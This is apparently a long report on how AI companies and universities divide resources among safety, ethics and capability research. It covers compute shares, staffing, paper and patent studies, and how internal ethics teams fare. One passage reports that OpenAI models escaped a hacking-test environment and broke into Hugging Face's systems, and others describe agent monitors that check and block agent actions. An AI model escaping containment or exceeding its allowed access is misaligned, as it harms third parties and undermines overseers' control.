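Safety's share of research compute in a single week may be unusual. Suppose that safety work uses 6 of every 100 research chips and one large training run uses 40. When the run ends and the company uses those 40 chips to serve customers, safety's share rises from 6 to 10 percent, although nobody has done any more safety research. The share can also stay at 6 percent while the number of chips used for safety doubles, if the company doubles its total research compute.

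Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model is reasonable. A researcher can ask an existing model a thousand dangerous questions using a tiny fraction of the chips that trained it. But the low 6 percent share could also be because safety researchers wanted more compute and could not get it. Anthropic could help settle the question by publishing how much compute its safety teams asked for and how much they received.

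The figure also depends on what counts as safety work. According to IT之家, one of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents checked more than a billion decisions in August 2026 before the agents acted on them, and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system reviews finished work and flags around 100,000 conversations a week for closer analysis, about 50 of which go to human reviewers. Such monitoring uses compute every day and may prevent serious harm, but most of it is not research. A company that counted it as safety work could report a much higher share than one that did not.

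In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an environment where their hacking skills were being tested and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI then introduced new monitoring for its riskiest work. The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the compute used by the work it covers, according to a figure that OpenAI published and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*.

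This 20 percent is not comparable with Anthropic's 6 percent and is unrelated to OpenAI's 2023 pledge to devote 20 percent of its compute to safety research. The monitoring would add about 2 percent to OpenAI's total compute if it covered a tenth of the company's work, and about 10 percent if it covered half. OpenAI also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. During such a pause, safety's share of research compute can rise steeply just because capability research uses less.

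OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) is closer in purpose to Anthropic's publication. It describes how OpenAI's researchers use coding agents, and reports that the agents lead them to write more code and run more experiments. A November sequel with the same main title also examines how researchers divide their time, and agent use relative to the cost of human labour. These measures mainly concern the speed of research. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher could also work on safety and alignment, so faster research could mean more safety research, but only if the company assigns its agents to it.

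Anthropic's disclosure is still an advance, since no company gave CBS News such a number when it asked.

### Staff and funding

A headcount would include people whom compute figures miss, such as a lawyer who studies liability or a philosopher who helps write a model's rules. But whoever does the count would have to decide how to treat engineers who spend only some of their time on safety. The share of researchers' time spent on safety is therefore a better measure than the number of people with "safety" in their job title, provided the company reports that time separately.

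Staff numbers are also becoming a weaker measure of how much research gets done as AI takes over more of the work. Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from its internal records into several hundred types and had Claude assess how far AI had automated each one. According to IT之家, Claude was leading about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work by August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Ten safety researchers who each direct dozens of agents may now get more done than 50 researchers could two years ago, but only if they have the compute to run the agents.

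Staff and compute need each other in any case. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, for progress in AI software:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Research needs both people to develop ideas and compute to test them. If safety research followed the same formula that describes progress in making AI more capable, a company that gave it 20 percent of its research labour and 6 percent of its compute would get nearly twice as much from it as a company of the same size that gave it 6 percent of both. Two companies that give safety research the same share of their compute can therefore make very different efforts. The difference would be even larger if safety research depends less on compute than the formula assumes, which may well be the case.

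Acknowledgements in papers offer some evidence about funding from outside the companies. In the conference count, 120 safety papers, or about one in 20, acknowledge Open Philanthropy. The next philanthropic funders are the Long-Term Future Fund, with ten papers, and the Future of Life Institute, with eight. Philanthropic support for published safety research has thus depended heavily on one donor, which is a weakness if that donor changes its priorities. However, acknowledgements do not show the size of a grant, and many grants pay for training, policy work or salaries that never lead to a conference paper.

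Governments can contribute compute as well as money. By 2024 the United States had set up an AI Safety Institute and a pilot programme to give researchers more computing power, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource. Semafor judged that these measures fell far short of industry's efforts, which included building enormous supercomputers. It concluded that safety researchers who needed that much compute would have to work for the companies.

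### Six percent of compute and a third of a budget

Anthropic's 6 percent looks very small beside the call for a third of research and development budgets. But a budget also pays for salaries, data and grants, and safety's share of those may be much higher than its share of compute. A simple formula connects the two:

safety's share of the budget = k × c + (1 − k) × s

Here k is the share of the research budget spent on compute, c is safety's share of that compute, and s is safety's share of the rest of the budget.

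A hypothetical company spends half of its research budget on compute and half on salaries and other costs. It uses 6 percent of its compute for safety, which is Anthropic's figure. If safety also gets 6 percent of salaries and other costs, its share of the whole budget is 6 percent. If it gets 30 percent of them, its share is 18 percent. For safety's share to reach a third, the company would have to spend about 61 percent of its salaries and other costs on safety.

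The larger the share of its research budget a company spends on compute, the harder it is to spend a third of that budget on safety. A company that gives safety 6 percent of its compute cannot reach a third if compute takes more than about 71 percent of the budget. If compute takes three quarters, safety's share cannot exceed 29.5 percent, even if every researcher works only on safety. These figures assume that an hour of compute costs the same whatever its use, and that the week in July was typical.

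Given Anthropic's figure, the company could meet the proposed one-third target only if compute took less than 71 percent of its research budget and safety took a very large part of the rest. That seems unlikely for a company that trains frontier models, but outsiders cannot be sure without the other numbers. Researchers who study how far AI is automating AI research have already proposed that companies track some of these numbers, including how research spending is split between capital and labour and how researchers spend their time.

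To make a proper comparison possible, a company would have to disclose:

- its total research and development budget, with separate amounts for compute, staff and grants to outside researchers;
- the compute that went to safety research, capability research, monitoring and customers over several months, including chips that stood idle;
- the share of staff time and salaries that went to safety research and to responsible AI research;
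- its definition of each category, and where it puts work such as alignment training that belongs to more than one;
- the compute that safety teams requested and did not get.

Dean and Larsen's proposal on compute shows how part of this could work. A company would log every job on its chips, recording the hours used, the person responsible, and the code and data involved. It would sort the jobs into categories, publish the totals about every two weeks, and let an outside auditor check them. Companies would first put the figures in the safety frameworks that SB 53, a Californian law, already requires, and later move them to financial reports, where false statements carry heavier penalties.

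Their invented example of a disclosure also shows how much safety's reported share depends on the total used. Capability research takes 64 percent of all compute, other research takes 4 percent, and misuse monitoring takes another 4 percent. If all the other research concerned safety, the company could truthfully report that safety took 4 percent of its compute, or about 6 percent of its research compute. If it also counted monitoring as safety research, it could raise the second figure to 11 percent.

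The design is better suited to its purpose, slowing capability research, than to measuring ethics and safety research. Dean and Larsen would have companies describe a random sample of projects outside capability research, with projects that use more compute more likely to be selected. A study of how a chatbot affects lonely teenagers might use almost no compute, so it would rarely be selected. Westover and Sheffield likewise treat activities that need little compute as negligible. That is sensible if the aim is to limit training, but the figures would leave out much responsible AI research. Measuring that research would also require data on staff and money.

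Dean and Larsen think strict auditing could keep measurement error to about 6 percent even if a company tried to cheat. If they mean 6 percent of all compute, the error could exceed the entire share for non-capability research in their example. An auditor could then confirm a sharp cut in capability research, but not a rise in safety research from 4 to 6 percent.

Anthropic wants its outside evaluators to verify measurements like these, but a recent assessment suggests that they may be able to check more than they can publish. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and their risks, examined internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative,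 on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the missing material. But much of that evidence was open to more than one interpretation, so readers cannot judge for themselves whether they would have come to the same conclusions. Detailed figures on compute could also help competitors, so companies have a reason to withhold them even when they have nothing to hide about safety.

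## How does company research differ from university research?

Universities devote a larger share of their AI research to ethical and social questions than companies do, while the leading AI companies concentrate on making models behave well before release. Neither has published much about the harms that appear once people use a model. Most of the evidence comes from two large comparisons of papers, one covering work through 2022 and the other through March 2025.

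### Responsible AI papers from firms and universities

In a paper revised in January 2026, Ahmed and colleagues defined an AI firm as any company with at least one American AI patent. They found 1,771 such firms, which published 679,919 peer-reviewed papers on all subjects from 2010 to 2022. For comparison, they collected 5,265,419 papers from 100 American universities that lead in computer science.

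To find the responsible AI research among these papers, the team trained a classifier on 930 examples of such research, mostly from the specialist conferences FAccT, AIES and EAAMO, and on 6,425 other papers. One part of the classifier used abstracts and supplied 70 percent of the final score. The other used titles and the names of journals and conferences. Papers that scored above 50 percent counted as responsible AI research. When the team checked 500 random papers by hand, the classifier had labeled 92.4 percent of them correctly. Counts based on experts' keywords and on a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, showed the same pattern.

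Of the 519 firms that had published any AI research, 34.5 percent had published at least one paper on responsible AI. The 100 firms with the most AI papers produced fewer responsible AI papers, relative to their other AI research, than the 100 universities did. IBM, Google and Microsoft were exceptions, with rates comparable to those of elite universities.

These figures are more representative of industry at large than of frontier developers. The 100 leading firms include Ford, Exxon Mobil and Pfizer, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. An oil company that uses machine learning to interpret seismic data has little reason to study whether chatbots treat people fairly, so its lack of responsible AI papers is hardly a failing.

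The method may also overcount university research on ethical AI. University papers come from every department, and the words that best define one topic, "equitable AI", include poverty, income, wealth and households, but nothing about AI. Some of these papers are probably ordinary economics. If the classifier mislabelled only one in a thousand university papers, it would add about 5,000 false examples, while the team's later analysis of topics covers only 10,408 university papers. Firms employ fewer economists and sociologists, so their counts should contain fewer errors of this kind.

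From 2018 to 2022, 33 firms presented research at FAccT, 28 at AIES and six at EAAMO, compared with more than 250 at each of ten general AI conferences. Size explains part of the gap, because the general conferences had on average more than 20 times as many papers, and a bigger conference attracts more firms whatever its subject.

The share of papers with at least one company author, a fairer measure, stayed between about 20 and 23 percent at the specialist conferences and rose from 29 to 37 percent at the general ones. Companies' share of the responsible AI papers at the general conferences also stayed roughly the same, so they had not simply moved that work there. In a wider sample of 36,022 responsible AI papers from journals and conferences, the share with a company author was about 15 percent or less each year.

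Companies' share of responsible AI research held steady, but they published more papers because the field was growing. Ahmed and colleagues cite the 2022 AI Index, which recorded a 71 percent rise in one year in company papers at the leading responsible AI conferences. In AI research generally, companies were gaining on universities.

The same data also contain good evidence in industry's favour. Half of the 50 most-cited papers at the three specialist conferences have company authors, compared with about a fifth of all the papers. Google contributed to ten of the 50 and Microsoft to nine, and six have only company authors. Some of this may be a general advantage, since *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites an earlier finding that AI papers with company authors attract more citations and online attention than purely academic ones. Even so,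 other researchers clearly find the work useful, which counts against dismissing it all as ethics washing.

### What each side writes about

Ahmed and colleagues compared the topics of the 10,408 responsible AI papers written only by university researchers with those of the 391 written only by company researchers. They grouped the abstracts into ten topics by shared vocabulary. Company papers concentrated on bias, fairness in algorithms, explainable AI and how people interact with AI. University papers also covered bias, but gave more attention to moral questions, equity and designing technology around people's needs. Both groups wrote about privacy and data governance.

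A count of particular words gave similar results. Company abstracts mentioned human rights and the environment less often than university abstracts and explainability more often, while words about preventing harm were about equally common in both. The results held when the team used a random sample of 400 university papers, so they are not just due to the universities' much larger output.

At the general AI conferences, company and university researchers wrote about largely the same topics, so the difference is specific to responsible AI. Commercial value is a plausible explanation. A bank that buys a credit-scoring model will pay for explainability because it needs to tell applicants why it rejected them, but few banks will pay for a study of whether the model should exist.

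Company research became broader at the specialist conferences, covering four of ten topics in 2018 and seven in 2022, while university research went from eight to all ten. Companies typically took up a topic after universities had introduced it. Ahmed and colleagues write in their main text that company research grew more concentrated over time, but these counts, from their appendix, suggest the opposite. The numbers are small, and a group that publishes fewer papers will usually cover fewer topics in any one year.

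### Patents as a test of whether findings reach products

Ahmed and colleagues looked at patents, which list earlier related work, to see whether research findings reach products. They searched more than 32 million citations in American patents for references to responsible AI papers. One IBM patent, on detecting unintended bias in chatbots, cites several, including one from the AIES conference.

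| Papers cited | Responsible AI papers | Other AI papers |
|---|---|---|
| Company papers, in all patents | 88 | 7,532 |
| University papers, in all patents | 396 | 15,236 |
| Company papers, in AI patents up to 2018 | 3 | 1,438 |
| University papers, in AI patents up to 2018 | 17 | 1,949 |

The gap exists partly because there are far fewer responsible AI papers to cite. Comparing citation rates roughly corrects for this. The team found 3,311 company papers with responsible AI keywords. If all of these count as responsible AI research, patents cited at most 2.7 percent of them, compared with 5.1 percent of company papers on all subjects. For universities, the same calculation gives 1.3 percent and 2.9 percent. Responsible AI papers were about half as likely as other papers to be cited in a patent, a much smaller gap than the one in the raw counts.

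The age of the papers may explain some of the remaining difference, since patents tend to cite older papers and much responsible AI research is recent. The AI patent data are especially unhelpful because they end in 2018, the year FAccT and AIES began.

Patents are also a weak measure of use, because companies don't patent decisions to abandon harmful products. IBM gave away its AI Fairness 360 toolkit, which contains more than 70 measures of fairness, and the software company Salesforce set up an Office of Ethical and Humane Use whose methods its product teams apply. Neither would necessarily appear in a patent citation. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge these other routes, and their evidence supports only the conclusion that responsible AI research seldom feeds into patented inventions.

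IBM, Microsoft and Google, which publish a lot of responsible AI research, also cite it most in their patents. This would fit with the idea that doing research helps a firm use other people's findings. It could also be because very large technology companies produce more research and more patents.

### Research before and after release

The patent and publication data end just as ChatGPT appeared and cover few of today's frontier developers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers a narrower group over a later period. It includes 9,439 papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University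 of Washington).

A keyword search and then a language model picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, a category that includes responsible AI and safety research. The language model used their titles and abstracts to sort them into eight subjects: alignment, testing and evaluation, ethics and bias, interpretability, privacy and security, policy, AI agents, and risks after release. The team divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

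By this measure, companies devoted 16 percent of their research to safety and reliability, compared with 12 percent for universities. This doesn't necessarily contradict Ahmed and colleagues, who trained their classifier mainly on work from ethics conferences, whereas Strauss and colleagues also counted work on alignment and security. Roytburg and Miller found that safety and ethics researchers rarely work together, so companies can easily lead in one kind of research and lag in the other.

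Company papers focus on alignment and on testing and evaluation, and both subjects have grown quickly. Companies do most of this work before releasing a model. For example, a team might train a model to refuse dangerous requests and then measure how often it still complies with a fixed list of them. Universities produce most of the influential research on ethics and bias, such as studies of whether a model gives worse medical advice to some groups of patients.

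Universities also do much of their testing in the laboratory. Strauss and colleagues had two language models examine the testing papers and found that only about 15 to 35 percent dealt substantively with what happens after release. The proportions were similar for companies and universities.

Laboratory tests can miss a lot because a model's answers depend on how people phrase their requests, how long they use it and what software surrounds it. A company that builds a service on a developer's model may leave out the filters that the developer uses in its own app. Strauss and colleagues found little or no published research on how many such companies install safeguards or how well these work, and only four papers in their collection deal with moderation and filtering.

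According to the journal version, *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (2026), companies' attention to bias has waned as commercial aims and fears of human extinction have taken precedence. Those fears may be sincere. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), participants from frontier companies said that discussions of self-improving AI were regular and encouraged at work, while academics described a culture of scepticism shaped by decades of unfulfilled promises. A researcher who expects such systems soon may believe that controlling them matters more than correcting a biased hiring tool.

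### The citation gap

On average, company papers have far more influence on other researchers than university papers do. Across all generative AI research, the universities in Strauss and colleagues' sample published 3,578 papers, which received 78,858 citations, or 22 per paper. The companies published 1,527 papers, which received 119,845 citations, or 78 per paper. OpenAI's papers averaged 278 citations. In safety and reliability research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations than any of the six universities.

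Even after allowing for differences in subject, Strauss and colleagues found that a company paper had about 4.5 times the odds of a university paper of being among the most-cited 1 percent. The true gap is probably wider, because their data lack OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which has around 13,000 citations.

Citations measure attention rather than quality. Thousands of researchers cite the papers describing OpenAI's models because they use the models in their own work. But attention also affects what others study. If most widely read safety papers are about aligning a model before release, doctoral students will find far more tools, data and readers for that topic than for a study of how chatbots affect lonely people.

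### Harms that appear in use

Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words related to high-risk uses and harms. Only 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers contained any of them. The rates in the table below are the team's counts divided by each group's total number of papers.

| Subject | Company papers | University papers | Per 1,000 company papers | Per 1,000 university papers |
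|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 24 | 28 | 16 | 8 |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 5 | 15 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 6 | 10 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 15 | 5 | 4 |
| Behaviour, including flattery, persuasion and addiction | 6 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 | 3 | 4 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Companies write about accuracy twice as often as universities do, which makes sense because customers notice when a model invents a fact. Universities write about medicine and misinformation almost three times as often as companies do. Both groups publish very little on behaviour and copyright. None of the papers on behaviour covers addiction or relationships with chatbots, although families had already sued Character.ai, which offers chatbot companions, over products they called addictive by design.

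Keyword counts are crude. The search would miss a paper on "emotional dependence" that used none of the chosen words, and it would include any paper with "financial" in its abstract. Only 18 percent of the finance papers and 26 percent of the medicine papers counted as safety research, so there may be even less work on harms in those fields than the table suggests.

A newer study, *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026), found the same neglect of effects on users' minds. Its search of papers at the main machine learning and language technology conferences found that ten of about 18,000 in 2025 dealt with cognitive and mental health. It found only two papers on addiction and none on deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practising because AI does the work. These topics also received far less attention than hate speech, dangerous content or factual errors in the technical reports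 that seven leading developers published with their models from 2022 to 2025.

Some of the reasons Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest apply to universities as well as companies. A researcher can label a single answer as toxic, but loss of critical thinking may only become visible over months of conversations. Academics need to publish regularly, so they prefer problems on which they can expect quick progress. Academic AI research also often follows industry's lead, because industry has the money, computers and talent. Chalkidis and Søgaard say this list rests heavily on their own perception, and they have not tested how much each reason matters.

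### A division of labour, or a gap

Some specialisation is sensible. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026), a broad survey of research papers, describes academia and industry as complementary, with universities concentrating on theory, efficiency and robustness and companies on applications. Developers have the unreleased models, so they are the obvious people to work on alignment before release. Chesterman and Loy think universities should pursue questions too speculative or long-term to appeal to shareholders. Companies rarely write about human rights, but this would not matter much if each side covered what the other left out.

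*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers issued when they released models and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. It scored how thoroughly each one covered seven social effects, from 0 for nothing to 3 for enough detail to understand the result properly. Developers averaged 0.77 and outside evaluators 2.64. Outsiders provided much of the detailed work on bias, harmful content and unequal performance.

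The method accounts for part of that difference. Outside studies entered the sample because they evaluated one of the seven effects, while a developer's report scored zero for every effect it left out. The trend within companies is harder to explain this way. Meta, for example, reported on bias in detail for its earlier Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent one. One developer told the researchers that bias was "something we downplay" in the current political climate.

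Outside researchers cannot study everything that developers leave out of their reports. Only 8 percent of the developers' reports mentioned the working conditions of the people who label data and filter disturbing content, and outside research almost never covered them either. An academic can test a chatbot for bias from a laptop, but cannot find out how many people labelled its training data, or in which countries, unless the developer discloses it. The same is true of the energy a model uses. Developers' reporting on environmental impact became much less detailed after the third quarter of 2023, so the difficulty of measuring that impact cannot fully explain why they now report less.

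Research on the harms AI models cause in use has a similar problem. Companies have records of what people ask and how models respond, but publishing them could expose bias, privacy leaks or manipulation and invite lawsuits. Universities are freer to publish, but they have no users of their own and mostly work with incidents reported in the press and small or outdated collections of conversations. The experts in *Studying People to Study AI* valued companies' data and talent but doubted the rigour and neutrality of their research. They also pointed out that companies and nonprofits often lack the ethics review that studies of human subjects require and that university review boards provide.

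Companies learn more from their users than they publish. Developers revise models in response to feedback, and Anthropic's Clio tool analyses conversations in its app while protecting users' privacy. Anthropic has also reported on people using Claude for recruitment fraud and malware. Strauss and colleagues undercount company work because they excluded system cards (the reports companies issue with new models) and did not collect papers from Meta's own website. They also found signs that companies, especially Google DeepMind, published less in 2024 than in 2023, which may reflect secrecy more than a loss of interest.

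Unpublished research can still protect users if a company acts on it. But other developers can't learn from it, and outsiders can't tell whether the company asked the difficult questions. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the technical reports that Strauss and colleagues left out and also found little on addiction and deskilling, so the omission is unlikely to be due only to where researchers looked.

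Strauss and colleagues propose that developers of high-risk systems share privacy-protected logs, with limited samples for vetted academics and deeper access for accredited auditors under confidentiality agreements. Regulators could demand the rest. In return, companies would receive some protection from liability, as American banks do when they report suspicious transactions. With such access, a university team could study whether a chatbot's heaviest users become more dependent on it over a year, which a laboratory test before release cannot show.

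## What happens to ethics and safety work inside a company?

More companies now employ people to do responsible AI work than in 2019, and those people have better tools and clearer duties. In most published studies, however, they can only advise. The managers in charge of a product decide whether to act on the advice, and their bosses judge them on launch dates and revenue. These studies mostly cover ordinary technology companies. Evidence about frontier developers comes mainly from news reports, which describe reorganised teams and dismissed researchers but also a few costly delays.

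### Who does the work, and what gets in the way

In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), Deng, Balayn and colleagues reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies published from 2019 to August 2025. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. A study had to involve people who work in industry, so a paper that only presented a new fairness tool did not qualify.

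Interviews were the most common method, used in 106 of the studies with an average of 27 people each. Twenty-eight studies used surveys and 26 used workshops. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch and question people as they work, and two ran controlled experiments.

The review found clear progress. In studies before 2023, many developers had never tested a model for fairness, and some discovered biases by accident or began to look for them after an informal chat at work. More recent studies describe routine tests and specialised jobs, such as responsible AI engineer or policy analyst. Some companies count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets. Most of this evidence compares different people at different companies, but in one study the review covers, Vaast interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023. They too thought that AI ethics had become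 a more important issue.

Specialists do only part of a company's ethics and safety work. Product managers and designers often coordinate it, and software engineers run many of the tests. But companies tend to assign engineers to building models first, and they hire few of the designers and policy experts the work also needs. Those they do hire often have little job security, and many report burnout from taking on tasks well outside their role.

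More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. The people who do this work usually have to fit it into schedules and budgets that product teams set, which may leave time for only a superficial check. Leaders often resist fixes that would cost money or delay a launch. The problem is worse at start-ups, which may not survive long enough to benefit from a good reputation.

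Lack of knowledge is almost as common a complaint. Deng and colleagues cite developers who ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that the model was fair. Giving such a team more power would not help much unless it also got training.

The figure of 120 counts papers that mention the problem, and several of them may draw on interviews with staff at the same large firms, so it does not show that three quarters of companies neglect this work. People who work on ethics also have an obvious reason to think their employer should spend more on it. Interviews are good evidence of how a finding gets ignored, but they cannot establish how often this happens. To measure that, researchers would need a list of a company's internal findings and a record of what it did about each one.

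Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, although their conclusions are unfavorable to the industry. A more serious limitation is that most of the studies cover older systems, such as models that score loan applications. Few examine generative AI, and Deng and colleagues call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where the pace and stakes may produce different problems.

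### Why a finding often loses to a launch date

The interview studies describe a similar sequence of events at many companies. Suppose a researcher on a fairness team tests a tool for ranking job applicants and finds that it ranks people lower if they have taken time off to raise children. The launch is three weeks away, and a fix would require new training data and another two months. The researcher can only recommend a delay, because the product manager controls the budget and the schedule. The manager will miss a quarterly target if the launch is late. The manager agrees that the fault is serious, launches on time and puts the fix on a list for later.

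*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) found that product teams usually welcomed conversations with ethics staff. The study drew on 25 interviews, 21 of them mainly with current or former responsible AI workers at technology companies. One interviewee, called Sam in the paper, remembered colleagues who were never antagonistic but would say, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch."

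Product teams often make the conflict worse by consulting the ethics staff only after they have trained the model, when changes are most expensive. Interviewees had better experiences when they joined a project at the design stage, because the team could still change direction without missing a deadline.

Authority matters even more. A former engineer told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice-president would support the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch. A company lawyer who objects to a product can cite a law, but ethics staff can often only try to persuade. Some avoid the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offer to help make a better product. This works well for faults that annoy customers, but less well for faults that harm other people.

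Performance targets put the burden of proof on whoever wants a delay. One interviewee, James, had interned at a company that made its money from users' attention. His team had to find evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving a harm alone than by slowing its platform down to prevent it. He never saw evidence that strong. The company did not demand similar proof that a new feature would be harmless.

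Frequent reorganisations also hurt people whose influence depends on whom they know. One interviewee, James, had three bosses in three months. Another, Dave, had started the AI ethics work at his company but left because he feared that if a serious problem came up near a launch, he would have to become a whistleblower without any protection.

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, but many refused to take part because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. The sample may therefore leave out the worst cases, or it may overrepresent people with grievances. A survey of algorithm auditors by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, which Ali and colleagues cite, supports the study's findings. In that survey, 80 percent of the auditors had made at least one recommendation that nobody implemented, though this does not show that companies ignore most advice.

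The problem is older than the current AI boom. In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people, nearly all responsible for ethics at large technology companies with offices in California. Almost all said outside criticism was a main reason their jobs existed. One said ethics never makes a company money but can save it a lot. A senior research manager warned that staff who see an ethics process as a pointless obstacle will skip it, "because they don't have to."

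Ali and colleagues found that ethics staff got products changed when they had good allies, but failed with similar problems when they did not. The same company can fix one fault and ignore another, depending on who was in the meeting, so ethics washing is too simple an explanation. A chief executive could make the results more consistent by giving the ethics team power to stop a launch, or by making fairness a main company target. Dave thought that such a target "would have just changed everything." No law prevents a company from doing either, so the weakness of ethics staff is a choice that managers could reverse.

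### Closed teams and disputed findings

The best-known dispute over a finding took place at Google. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's ethical AI team, left after managers asked her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation after she threatened to resign unless it met her conditions. Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, said the paper ignored too much relevant research and its authors had not allowed enough time for internal review.

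In February 2021, Google also fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, who had been gathering evidence about how the company had treated Gebru. Google said Mitchell had broken its rules by moving confidential files out of the company.

The paper came out at the FAccT conference that March and became famous, so Google's objections did not keep its contents from the public. The effect on other researchers is harder to measure, because some may since have chosen safer subjects, and there would be no record of the papers they didn't write. Many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed mentioned Gebru, a Black woman, as proof of the risks that people from marginalised groups take in this field.

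Other cases involve whole teams. In March 2023, as part of 10,000 job cuts, Microsoft laid off the remaining members of its ethics and society team, who helped product designers apply the company's principles. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the rules, and said it was investing more in responsible AI overall. Even if that is true, the company lost people who turned rules into product changes, and the interview studies suggest that such people are in short supply.

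Later that year, Meta broke up its Responsible AI team. *硅谷大厂又不需要伦理学家了* (波波夫, 2026), an article from the research institute of the Chinese technology company Tencent, says that Meta wanted to develop large models faster and that its ethics reviews became a rubber stamp. Meta said that most of the team would move to its generative AI group and continue to support responsible AI work across the company. Both accounts could be right. Researchers who join a product group can raise problems at the design stage, but they then report to a manager who has to meet the launch date.

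Chloé Bakalar, an ethicist formerly on Meta's team, later became head of ethics at OpenAI. She left in summer 2026 after less than a year, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* (2026). 波波夫 describes her as OpenAI's only full-time ethicist and blames commercial pressure and a lack of support. OpenAI praised her work and said it would no longer have a single chief ethics officer. Spreading the responsibility might bring ethics into more projects, but it could also leave nobody responsible for raising objections.

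OpenAI reorganised its safety work in the same summer, two years after it dissolved its Superalignment team. In July it merged safety with research under a new vice-president, as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, prepared to leave, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). A month later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses whether models could cause a catastrophe. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) repeated the report. OpenAI denied it and said the team still existed, according to an update to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

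In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust". The three accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety, and OpenAI defended its decision, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). A company may have good reason to dismiss someone who leaks its secrets, and outsiders can rarely tell whether that happened. Even so, the dismissals could discourage colleagues from raising concerns. Discontent extends beyond OpenAI. Safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit in a single week in February 2026, according to *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026).

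Team closures and resignations are easy to count, but they are a poor measure of how much research continues, because a company can close a team while keeping all its members on the same work, or ignore a team that still exists. It would be more useful to know how many researchers remained a year later, whether they could still publish, and how often they delayed a product before and after the change.

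### Research that changed a product

In one well-documented case, Twitter acted on its own research. Users complained in 2020 that its picture-cropping software tended to choose white faces over Black ones. Twitter's researchers tested the software on pairs of faces and found a 4 percent difference from equal treatment in favour of white people and an 8 percent difference in favour of women. In 2021 the company published the results and began showing most pictures uncropped on its phone app.

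The team faced few of the usual obstacles, because users had already embarrassed Twitter in public and the company lost little by dropping the feature. Twitter laid off most of the team in November 2022, after Elon Musk bought the company.

OpenAI made a larger sacrifice when it paused training in August 2026. Voss (2026), in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines*, reports that the pause came after cybersecurity researchers rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" under the company's safety framework. The rating is less certain than the pause because the report of it comes from a small news site. The pause also followed the break-in at Hugging Face, so a public accident may have prompted it as much as research did.

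Successes of this kind probably happen more often than the public knows. Metcalf and colleagues note that companies rarely discuss products they chose not to launch. If a researcher persuades a team to drop a harmful feature, outsiders never learn that it existed. They may not hear about refused sales either. One person Metcalf and colleagues interviewed had used the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to write a practical guide for turning away customers.

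Secrecy also hides failures. Metcalf and colleagues also found that companies tend not to address biases their own researchers have discovered until an outsider exposes them. Without access to internal records, nobody can say which kind of hidden case is more common.

### Companies that mostly use AI

Companies that buy their AI systems can still study how those systems affect customers and staff. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) covers 2,972 mostly large companies in 11 sectors, from banks to mining. A language model searched their annual reports, policies and websites, and recorded only explicit statements. Analysts checked at least a tenth of the sample, and companies could correct and add to their entries.

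In the survey, 72 percent of the companies reported no AI impact assessment, a study of whom a system might affect and how.

| What companies report | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| An AI strategy | 43.7% |
| Oversight of AI by the board or a committee | 40% |
| At least one kind of impact assessment | 28% |
| Data protection assessment | 18% |
| Privacy assessment | 14% |
| Environmental assessment | 11% |
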